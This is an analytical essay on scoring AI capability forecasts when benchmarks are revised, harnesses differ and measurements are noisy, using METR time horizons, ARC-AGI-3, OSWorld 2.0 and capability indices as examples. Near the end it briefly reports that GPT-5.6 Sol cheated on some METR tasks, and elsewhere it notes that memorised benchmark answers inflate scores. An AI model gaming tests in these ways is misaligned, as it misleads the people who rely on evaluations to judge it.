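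The last two rows mix vintages, each taking the starting point from one suite and the outcome from the other. This is an easy mistake to make when the forecast is in an old blog post and the outcome is on a current web page. One mixture makes the forecast look worse than it does on either suite, and the other makes it look better.

Mixing results from TH1 and TH1.1 distorts growth estimates more over longer periods. From GPT-4 (November 2023 version) to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on TH1 and 59-fold on TH1.1. Comparing GPT-4's TH1 figure with GPT-5's TH1.1 figure would give 25-fold growth, which neither suite shows.

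The "No" in the second row is uncertain because METR's interval for GPT-5's horizon doesn't account for the uncertainty in the starting value, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which has a TH1.1 interval of 32 to 106 minutes. If the errors in the two horizons were independent, the ratio between them would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in each direction, and an outcome 2.1 times the forecast would be within that range. But the errors are probably correlated, because both models attempted the same tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor falls to about 1.9 and the forecast fails. METR has published the underlying data, so a checker could resample the tasks and calculate the ratio directly.

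Some people were already judging forecasts against the first GPT-5 figures in August 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter, β-redex, called the second figure strong evidence against one of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. That model predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. If the revision had raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by the same 55% as its 50% horizon, it would have been 39 minutes, still only about a sixth of the forecast. But more than four months of the year remained, so β-redex's argument depended on another forecast, that no much better AI model would appear by December.

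### A new suite for longer tasks

METR's November 2026 update introduced TH2, a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues joined the old and new suites and reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months means progress has sped up depends on the earlier figure used for comparison. Newsroom America says METR's original plot showed a doubling time of four months, which would make the change small. But the original paper reported seven months, and by that measure the pace has nearly doubled. Four months is much closer to METR's later estimates, such as 131 days for models since 2023 on TH1.1.

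A trend that spans two suites also depends on how scores on one compare with scores on the other. Suppose the same model scores 12 hours on an old suite and 18 on a new one. If a researcher plots earlier models on the old suite and later ones on the new suite without adjusting for the difference, the trend line jumps by 50% at the switch. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that jump looks like about two months of progress.

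The new suite also affects forecasts made before it existed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. METR considers TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nearly all of the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles is too high to check reliably on that suite. A checker could use TH2 instead, but 24 hours on TH2 may be easier or harder to reach than 24 hours on the old scale.

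Forecasts of fast progress are especially likely to have this problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add much longer ones as models improved. If progress had stalled at 10 hours, TH1.1 could have settled the forecast. Because models improved beyond what the suite could measure, the result now depends on tasks the forecaster had never seen.

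### Faulty questions and withdrawn tests

Revisions of mathematics and programming benchmarks more often correct mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest section, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Removing seven problems from a benchmark can change whether a forecast counts as correct. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, solving 42 of its 43 problems. If the seven removed problems counted as failures, the score would be 42 out of 50, or 84%. A forecast that a model would reach 90% would then be right on the corrected version and wrong on the original. Marking a model wrong on a faulty problem is a poor way to measure mathematical ability, but a resolution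 rule that specifies "the original 50 problems" requires it.

Corrections also make very small forecast errors hard to interpret. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey missed the main FrontierMath score by only 0.7 percentage points. On a set of 300 problems, re-marking three answers moves the score by one percentage point, more than the forecast error. The forecast was still close, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

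OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of serious flaws in the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems in February 2026, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

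Bad tests lower scores by marking correct work as wrong, while memorized answers can raise them by letting a model pass without solving the problem. Adding 16 points to an old score therefore cannot correct it.

The bad tests also make high forecasts harder to interpret. In the discussion under tdo's post, Aaron Staley said that *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, and that the actual score was 75%. A model that failed the 82 faulty problems but solved all the others would score 83.6%. A model could score higher, because a faulty test can still accept some correct solutions, but reaching 85% might have required some luck or memorisation as well as programming skill. The forecast score was too high, but it is less clear how far the forecast overestimated the models' ability.

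If a benchmark is withdrawn while a question is still open and developers stop reporting results, the best published score stops rising even if models keep improving. Judging the question by the last published score then favours people who forecast slow progress. Cancelling it may deny people who forecast fast progress credit they were about to earn, because testers often abandon a benchmark when models get close to the top score. Another organisation can keep running the test, but the forecast then becomes one about scores under that organisation's setup.

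Naming a replacement benchmark in advance helps only if the replacement lasts. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it retracted that recommendation in July. A question writer who had followed its advice would have needed another benchmark.

### What economists do about revisions

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades, because statistical agencies keep revising figures such as gross domestic product for years after first publishing them. In *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001), Dean Croushore and Tom Stark collected US economic data as they stood in each quarter from 1965 onwards. Researchers can use the collection to test a forecasting method with only the figures available at the time, and then choose which later version of the data to treat as the outcome.

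Testing a forecasting method on revised figures can make it look better than it was. One simple rule measures growth from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumes the same rate will continue. With TH1 data, the rule gives a doubling time of 175 days and predicts a time horizon of 107 minutes for GPT-5. With TH1.1 data, it gives 117 days and predicts 158 minutes, well inside the TH1.1 interval. But nobody could have made the 158-minute forecast before GPT-5 came out, because METR had not yet revised the GPT-4 figure.

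This rule also does about equally well on either suite, as long as the start and the outcome come from the same suite. The outcome is 1.29 times the forecast on TH1 and 1.35 times on TH1.1, compared with 1.45 and 2.10 times under the fixed seven-month rule. The revision made the whole trend steeper. This rule adjusts for that because it recalculates growth from the revised data, while the fixed rule keeps a rate from an old paper.

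Economists also ask whether a revision was predictable. In *News or Noise* (1986), N. Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro distinguish two kinds of revision. A revision is "news" if the first figure made the best use of the information then available, so nobody could have predicted the change from that figure. If the first figure was instead the true value plus a measurement error, the revision removes "noise" and is partly predictable, because unusually high first figures tend to be revised down. They found that revisions to US national output behaved mostly like news.

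AI results can have both kinds of revision. Barry found that the longest human times tend to be overestimates. This is noise, and someone who knew about it could expect a better measurement to lower the longest horizons. Switching to new tasks fits neither category well, because it changes the quantity being measured. The closest equivalent in economics is a change of definition, such as the decision by US statisticians in 2013 to count research and development as investment, which raised GDP figures for past years too. After such a change, economists often score old forecasts against the last figures published under the old definition. Under that practice, the GPT-5 forecast would be scored against TH1.

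### Which version to score against

Scoring forecasts against the *first published value* is quick and final, and that value usually measures what the forecaster had in mind. But it also rewards forecasters for predicting what the tester will announce, including any mistakes. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its public list on 20 February 2026 and 11 days later corrected a regularization mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. Under this rule, a forecaster who had noticed the mistake and predicted the corrected value would have lost to someone who had not noticed it.

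Scoring against the *latest value* rewards forecasters for predicting the truth, provided that later versions mainly remove errors. But any new revision can change the verdict. From August 2025 to January 2026, the seven-month forecast for GPT-5 would have been inside the interval, and from then on it would have been outside. The latest value may also be missing for some models, since METR initially re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had measured on TH1. If the tester has changed what the test measures, this rule compares the forecast with the wrong quantity, even if the new measurement is accurate.

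Checkers can avoid changes of definition by using a *frozen copy* of the benchmark. They keep the tasks, harness and scoring fixed and run each new model on them, so forecasters are scored on exactly what they said they were forecasting. Someone has to maintain and pay for the old test. METR still displays its TH1 results, but they stop at November 2025. A frozen test also keeps its known errors, its public questions can leak into training data, and models eventually reach the maximum score. It works best for forecasts that end within a year or so.

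The remaining option is to *rescale the forecast* using models that have results on both versions, which rewards forecasters for predicting progress relative to other models. For the GPT-5 forecast, a fair conversion leaves out GPT-5 itself, because its result is the outcome. The other six models in METR's table can be used to fit a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(TH1.1 horizon) = a + b × log(TH1 horizon)

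The fitted slope b is about 1.24, and the line converts the TH1 forecast of 95 minutes to 103 minutes on TH1.1. Because the slope is above 1, a proportional increase on TH1 corresponds to a larger one on TH1.1, so a doubling on TH1 becomes an increase by a factor of about 2.4.

However, the two versions of GPT-4 account for nearly all of this stretching. If the checker uses only the four models from 2025, the slope is almost exactly 1 and the new suite simply raises horizons by about 16%. The forecast then becomes 111 minutes. Both results are below GPT-5's TH1.1 interval, which starts at 117 minutes, but the second misses by only six. Choosing the models after seeing the outcome therefore gives the checker some influence over the verdict.

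A conversion that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular model. GPT-5 scored 138 minutes on TH1, which both of these lines convert to about 160 on TH1.1, but its TH1.1 score was 214. A forecaster who had predicted GPT-5's TH1 result exactly would appear to be 25% too low after rescaling. With so few models to compare, this method is better for checking forecasts about the general trend than about a single model.

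Linking the suites through their shared tasks uses more of the data. TH1 and TH1.1 share 102 unchanged tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian use item-response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. The shared tasks keep the scale fixed while testers add or remove others. Linking is harder when the new tasks are much longer, as in TH2. Weak models fail nearly all of the long tasks and strong models pass nearly all of the short ones, so only the models in between give much information about how the difficulty of the long tasks compares with that of the short ones.

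## When benchmarks and test conditions give different scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. Because both appeared on the same day, a checker can't ask which came first, as they could after a revision. Both scores are correct, and neither replaces the other. They come from different harnesses, and a forecast could be nearly right by one score and badly wrong by the other.

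### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the AI's number of actions with a person's:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

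An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1%.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model has to write notes to keep information for later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features carry the model's private reasoning over from one request to the next and condense long sessions so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

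OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much test conditions can affect a score. In July the company investigated the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the session passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth of the output tokens.

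ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores and costs at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
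| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points, so no fixed correction converts one score into the other. Reasoning effort changes scores a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness. Each headline score is the best of six, and the two come from different effort levels. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be chance.

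In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. In a footnote, the company said that it had changed two settings to better match real-world use, and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark. ARC Prize made the narrower claim that the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures a model's performance with its developer's own features. It called Astra a step change, but said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI).

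François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had already proposed a criterion for fair test settings in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. A test with Duke University gives good reason to exclude custom harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's settings meet Chollet's criterion, so the higher score of 99.9% is a legitimate measure of what the model can do with ordinary memory features.

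Astra's 99.9% score is not a legitimate measure of its lead over other models. OpenAI's results table puts it in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without saying so. Astra scored 8 times as high as Sol when both used the Standard harness, but the table makes the ratio almost 13 because it compares scores from different harnesses.

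Other models might gain just as much from a better harness. Strands Agents claims to have reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 using its own open-source harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, most of Astra's lead over Opus 5 would disappear once both models had a good harness.

### Three wordings, three outcomes

Suppose a forecaster predicted in the spring of 2026 that the best ARC-AGI-3 score by 3 September would be 60%. "Best score" could have at least three reasonable definitions. All three use the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test leading models and does not publish.

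| Wording | Outcome | Forecast of 60% | Did it reach 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in the Standard harness | 62.7% | 2.7 points too low | No |
| Best score ARC Prize has published, in any harness | 99.9% | 39.9 points too low | Yes |
| Best score from a run costing under $10,000 | 30.2%, if Claude Opus 5's run cost less than that | 29.8 points too high | No |

The third wording follows ARC Prize's own rules. Its testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carries a note that it shows only systems below that cost. Every Astra run cost more. ARC Prize evidently made an exception, since it published the scores and said it would list both harnesses on the leaderboard. Someone resolving a question by the written rules could still exclude Astra. With a limit of $20,000, four runs in the Provider Adapter harness would count, but none in the Standard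 harness.

Even "the Standard-harness score according to ARC Prize" is ambiguous. TNW noticed that Chollet gave the score as 66% in a post, while the published table lists 62.7%. A question with a threshold of 65% would resolve differently depending on which figure the judge used, though the table is the better source.

For a forecast made in spring, the Standard harness is the fairest choice because the official leaderboard at that time tested models only without custom harnesses, and any trend the forecaster extended came from those scores. The best score in any harness is also a sensible target, but it can rise without any new model as more people try more harnesses on the old ones.

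### Tools, budgets and attempts

Access to tools can affect a score as much as memory can. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

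The number of steps a test allows can change which model scores highest. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Testers limit the number of steps, where a step is one round of looking at the screen and acting. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks within 150 steps and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6%. Within 500 steps, GPT-5.5 still completed 13%, but Opus 4.7 reached 13.9%. The steps also weren't equivalent, because GPT-5.5 could take several actions in each one while Opus 4.7 took one. When Opus 4.7 could also take several, it completed 18.2%.

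The number of attempts is easy to overlook because testers often report it only in a table heading or a note. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. It is tempting to convert one kind of score into the other by treating attempts as independent:

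success within four attempts = 1 − (1 − success in one attempt)⁴

For Sol this gives 96%, far above the actual 68.7%, because Sol mostly failed the same tasks repeatedly, much as METR's models did on its time-horizon tasks. To check a forecast about one attempt, a checker therefore needs a result measured with one attempt, which can't be calculated from a four-attempt result.

### OSWorld 2.0: a comparison that cannot be made

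XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the June paper that introduced the benchmark, reports a best score of 20.6%, for Claude Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra. Based on these two scores, computer-use ability appears to have more than tripled in three months.

Most of that difference comes from the scoring method. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. Under full-completion scoring, a model gets credit for a task only if it passes every checkpoint. Under partial-credit scoring, it gets a share of the credit for the checkpoints it passes. Opus 4.8's run scored 20.6% by the first method and 54.8% by the second. Changing the scoring method therefore accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the two headline scores, without any change of model.

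The remaining 18 points are not a clean measure of progress either, because OpenAI used a later release of the tasks and only the offline set, the part of the benchmark that works without internet access. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this set has 82 of the 108 tasks. The closest like-for-like comparison is in OpenAI's table, where Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% on the same set with partial credit, 7 points below Astra.

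OpenAI's announcement gives no full-completion score for Astra, and the partial score isn't enough to infer one, because some models turn partial progress into finished work more often than others. In the XLANG Lab paper, four runs had partial scores between 48.9% and 49.5%, but full-completion scores between 13.0% and 18.5%.

The original OSWorld, which AI Digest's survey asked about, used pass/fail marking, so forecasters did not have to choose between full completion and partial credit. They now have to choose, because OSWorld 2.0 has both kinds of score. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts full completion and keeps partial credit in a data file. A forecast of 70% for September would look accurate against OpenAI's announcement but far too high against full-completion scores, the highest of which on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is 44.3%.

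Different testers also get different results for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score is 62.7% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, 64.1% in the *RSIAgent* paper and 65.7% in OpenAI's table. That 3-point spread is almost half of Astra's 7-point gain. Snorkel AI's leaderboard also lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort and with the same tool setting, but the scores are 77.7% and 68.3%. Either some other condition differed or results vary a lot between runs.

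*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes another setup, in which the agent can run shell commands as well as click and type. Qwen3.7-Plus both takes the test and does the part of the marking that requires judgement. In the official runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 does that part, which decides about 12% of the total score. A model may be lenient or strict when it marks its own work, so a careful forecast question would name the marking model as well as the harness.

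Tables that compile other people's results can hide such differences. Zhu and colleagues report that their system of open models scored 79.0% on the 82 offline tasks after practising in the test environment with the target task as a guide. Without practice it scored 72.0%, while Astra scored 72.6%. Their table also lists Opus 4.8 under the heading for 82 tasks, but its scores of 20.6% and 54.8% are the ones XLANG Lab measured on all 108.

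A similar problem arises on ARC-AGI-3 when models are tested on different sets of games. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 38.3%, had beaten Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games, while Opus 5's came from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet in the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private games. These figures don't show which model would have won on the same games.

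Companies have an obvious reason to prefer test conditions that give their models higher scores. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that five results had changed after publication, mostly but not always in Astra's favour. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to decide in advance whose test run will count.

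### Joining benchmarks into an index

A forecaster can avoid depending on a single benchmark by using a capability index. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, assume that every model has one ability and every benchmark one difficulty, both on the same scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for its time horizons. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b is higher for benchmarks whose tasks are similar in difficulty, because a small gain in ability then raises the score a lot. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the known scores.

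Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks, A and B, both have a slope of 1, and A has a difficulty of 0.

| | Score on A | Score on B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model 3 | not tested | 88% | 4 |

Model 2's score on A implies an ability of 2. It scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty must also be 2. Model 3 scores 88% on B, so its ability is 4. The index can therefore compare Models 1 and 3 even though they have no benchmark in common, and it predicts that Model 3 would score about 98% on A.

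The same links explain why old scores shift. Suppose a tester reruns Model 2 on B with a better harness and it now scores 73%. B must be easier than it seemed, with a difficulty of 1, so Model 3's estimated ability drops from 4 to 3 although nobody has retested Model 3.

Real shifts should be much smaller, because most benchmarks have many links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark, and dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The weakest links are to new, hard benchmarks. Almost every model scores near zero on them at first, so the scores are little help in estimating how hard those benchmarks are, and the researchers think their method overestimates their difficulty. As better models arrive, these estimates should fall, and other scores should move with them.

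The scale is also arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI uses different units for its public index, where GPT-5 scores about 150 instead of 2.65.

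Published revisions can be small. Epoch AI's tables have put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. A forecast of o1's score to the nearest point would hardly notice. However, small shifts become large when someone converts the index into time horizons. Ho and colleagues use this formula:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

On their original scale, an increase of 0.1 in ability multiplies the horizon by about 1.45. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is larger, at 0.14.

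A question about the index can reduce these problems by using a ratio within one edition, such as a new model's lead over GPT-4 divided by GPT-5's lead over GPT-4. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the ratio, but re-estimating individual models' scores can, so the question still needs to name the edition.

An index combining several benchmarks is a more durable target than a single benchmark. It can continue after a benchmark is saturated or its owner withdraws it, and one odd result affects it less. But it does not remove harness effects. Ho and colleagues took many scores from outside sources, which often tested different models in different harnesses. If one developer's models are usually tested under better conditions, averaging over more benchmarks will not correct for that advantage.

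### Whether there is one ability to measure

Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions to their assumption that one number describes a model well enough. Claude models did better than the index predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Two models with the same index can therefore score quite differently on a particular test. Adding more programming benchmarks to the index would probably raise the index scores of models that specialise in programming.

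Louis Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the assumption on benchmarks meant to represent paid work. He used a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, for which one organisation runs all the tests in a single harness. This removes much of the problem of mixed test conditions. His data cover 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, and 421 model configurations. The same model at two reasoning levels counts as two configurations. The main tests use the 96 configurations that have all 12 scores. Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the hypotheses that failed.

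In his structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own. He used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden traits, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. To decide how many factors to keep, he compared the real data with random data of the same size, and only one factor stood out. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic ones correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. By this test, the economic benchmarks do not measure a distinct ability.

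The predictive test had a different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either a single general factor or three factors. He recalculated the factors in each round so that the hidden scores could not affect them. Three factors predicted better, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1, so this gain is only about 4% of the error from always guessing the average, but the interval excludes zero.

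The tests give different results because a second trait can improve predictions without being specific to the economic benchmarks. Suppose models differ in how well they handle long documents as well as in general ability. Knowing how well a model handles long documents would help predict its score on a banking benchmark, but also on some academic tests, so the banking benchmark would not form a separate group with the other economic ones. Zhu's results fit this explanation, because the extra factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks.

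The evidence for several abilities rather than one is not strong. The three-factor version departed from the original plan, and none of the usual rules for choosing the number of factors selected it, although two, four or five factors also beat one. The advantage over one factor appeared with linear prediction methods, which had the lowest errors, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Zhu also hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could still help predict it.

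The study supports using a general index to track broad progress, but gives some reason not to use it to forecast results on a particular benchmark. It also suggests caution about crediting people who predict the index correctly. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor, so a forecaster who knows only when a model will come out can already predict much of its score on the index.

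## Scoring a forecast when the outcome is uncertain

Even after a checker settles on one benchmark version and one harness, the outcome may be a range. For example, METR's TH1.1 estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480. In other cases, the checker has two answers and good arguments for each.

Weather researchers have the same problem, because instruments make errors and nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that ordinary scoring rules reward forecasting the observations rather than the truth, so they can favour the forecaster who is worse at predicting the truth. If the quality of the observations changes over time, these rules can also hide real changes in skill. This could happen with time horizons. METR's error bars have widened as models approach the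 limit of its tasks, so forecasters could seem to be getting worse only because the measurements have become less certain.

### Quantities with measurement error

Taking the logarithm of the ratio of outcome to forecast makes an outcome of twice the forecast and an outcome of half the forecast count as equally large errors. Let s be the forecaster's stated uncertainty and τ the uncertainty in the measured outcome, both as standard deviations on the log scale. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the standardized error is:

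z = (ln outcome − ln forecast) / √(s² + τ²)

Take the forecast of 102 minutes for GPT-5, which came from extending METR's seven-month doubling time. Suppose the forecaster's s was 0.35, which means being 95% sure that the answer would lie between about 51 and 203 minutes. METR's interval gives the measurement spread:

τ = (ln 480 − ln 117) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.36

The log error is ln(214/102), or 0.74. Ignoring measurement error gives a z of 0.74/0.35 = 2.1. Including it gives 0.74/0.50 = 1.5. If errors follow a normal curve, a z of at least 2.1 in either direction occurs about 3% of the time, and one of at least 1.5 about 14%. By the usual 5% standard, the forecast fails only if measurement error is ignored.

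METR's interval is slightly asymmetric even on a log scale. Only its lower half matters for a forecast that was too low, and that half alone gives a τ of 0.31 and a z of 1.6.

Measurement error also makes good forecasters look overconfident. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) shows that a perfect forecast appears too narrow when the observations vary more than the truth. With the two spreads in the GPT-5 example, an ideal forecaster's 80% intervals would contain the measured outcome only 63% of the time. Bessac and Naveau also simulated a statistical test of whether a forecast is perfect. With uncorrected scores, the test rejected perfect forecasts too often, and it did so more often as the noise increased.

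The standardized error is useful for judging one forecast, but it can't rank forecasters, because anyone can get a small z by claiming to be very unsure. A ranking needs a *proper score*, one for which no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. For a normal forecast on the log scale, one proper score is the log score (leaving out a constant):

ln s + (ln outcome − ln forecast)² / (2s²)

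Lower scores are better, and the first term penalizes vague forecasts. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) gives Ferro's correction to this score, which subtracts τ² from the squared error. Noise adds τ² to the squared error on average, so subtracting it gives the right average. For the GPT-5 forecast, the squared error falls from 0.55 to 0.42. If the forecast had matched the measurement exactly, the corrected squared error would have been negative, which makes no sense for a single forecast, so the correction only works as an average over many forecasts.

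Adding τ² to the forecaster's variance, as the formula for z does, is a different operation. Slides from a workshop at ECMWF (2007), the European weather forecasting centre, explain that adding observation error to a forecast treats that error as the forecast's own and makes the forecast less sharp. The alternative is to treat the observation as wrong. The slides call this distinction important for yes/no events.

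Bessac and Naveau propose another correction, which averages the score over all the values the truth might have, given the measurement. It has the same average as Ferro's and varies less from one forecast to the next. But the checker must say how likely each true value was before the measurement. Weather researchers can estimate this from decades of past weather, whereas the obvious source for AI is the trend the forecast is supposed to test. Suppose the checker's prior expectation for GPT-5 was also 102 minutes, with a spread of 0.35. Combining it with METR's measurement gives a best estimate of 146 minutes, about halfway back to the forecast on the log scale, so the forecast looks better partly because the checker had assumed it.

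### Errors that the starting point shares with the outcome

The formula for z doesn't work when the forecast and the outcome share some measurement error. The 102-minute forecast has this problem because METR measured its starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same tasks as GPT-5. If those tasks were all 30% shorter than METR thought, the forecast and the outcome would both be too high by the same factor, and the ratio between them wouldn't change.

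If τ₀ is the measurement spread of the starting point, τ₁ that of the outcome and ρ the correlation between their errors, the combined variance is:

s² + τ₀² + τ₁² − 2ρτ₀τ₁

Here, s covers only the forecaster's uncertainty about growth. METR's interval of 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a τ₀ of about 0.31.

| Correlation between the two errors | Combined spread | Standardized error |
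|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.9 |

The correlation therefore determines whether the forecast was an ordinary miss or close to a failure. METR's published intervals don't show the correlation, because METR calculates each model's interval separately. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that correlated performance makes the error bars for comparisons between models "a bit smaller". In a reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR researcher went further, arguing that differences between models are generally significant because most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite.

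The same reasoning applies to choosing which errors to count. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry's note on curve fitting, points out that the published intervals leave out noise in the human task times. Enlarging τ to include this noise makes sense for a forecast of the absolute horizon based on other evidence, such as interviews with engineers. For a forecast that extends METR's own figures, some of this error would cancel, so adding all of it would be too generous to the forecaster.

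Shared errors also limit what a checker can learn from many forecasts. If ten forecasts about ten models all come out 20% too low, the forecasters may have underestimated progress each time, or a single task suite that was too easy may have inflated all ten scores.

### When almost any forecast passes

As τ grows, z shrinks, so a sufficiently noisy measurement makes every forecast look acceptable. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. With a forecast spread of 0.35, any forecast between about 2.8 and 52 hours would have a z below 1.96. The range is even wider for GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR left out the attempts in which the model cheated, the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours, and forecasts from about 2 hours to more than 2,000 would pass. These limits are rough because both intervals are lopsided, but people can learn very little about a forecaster from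 a test this easy.

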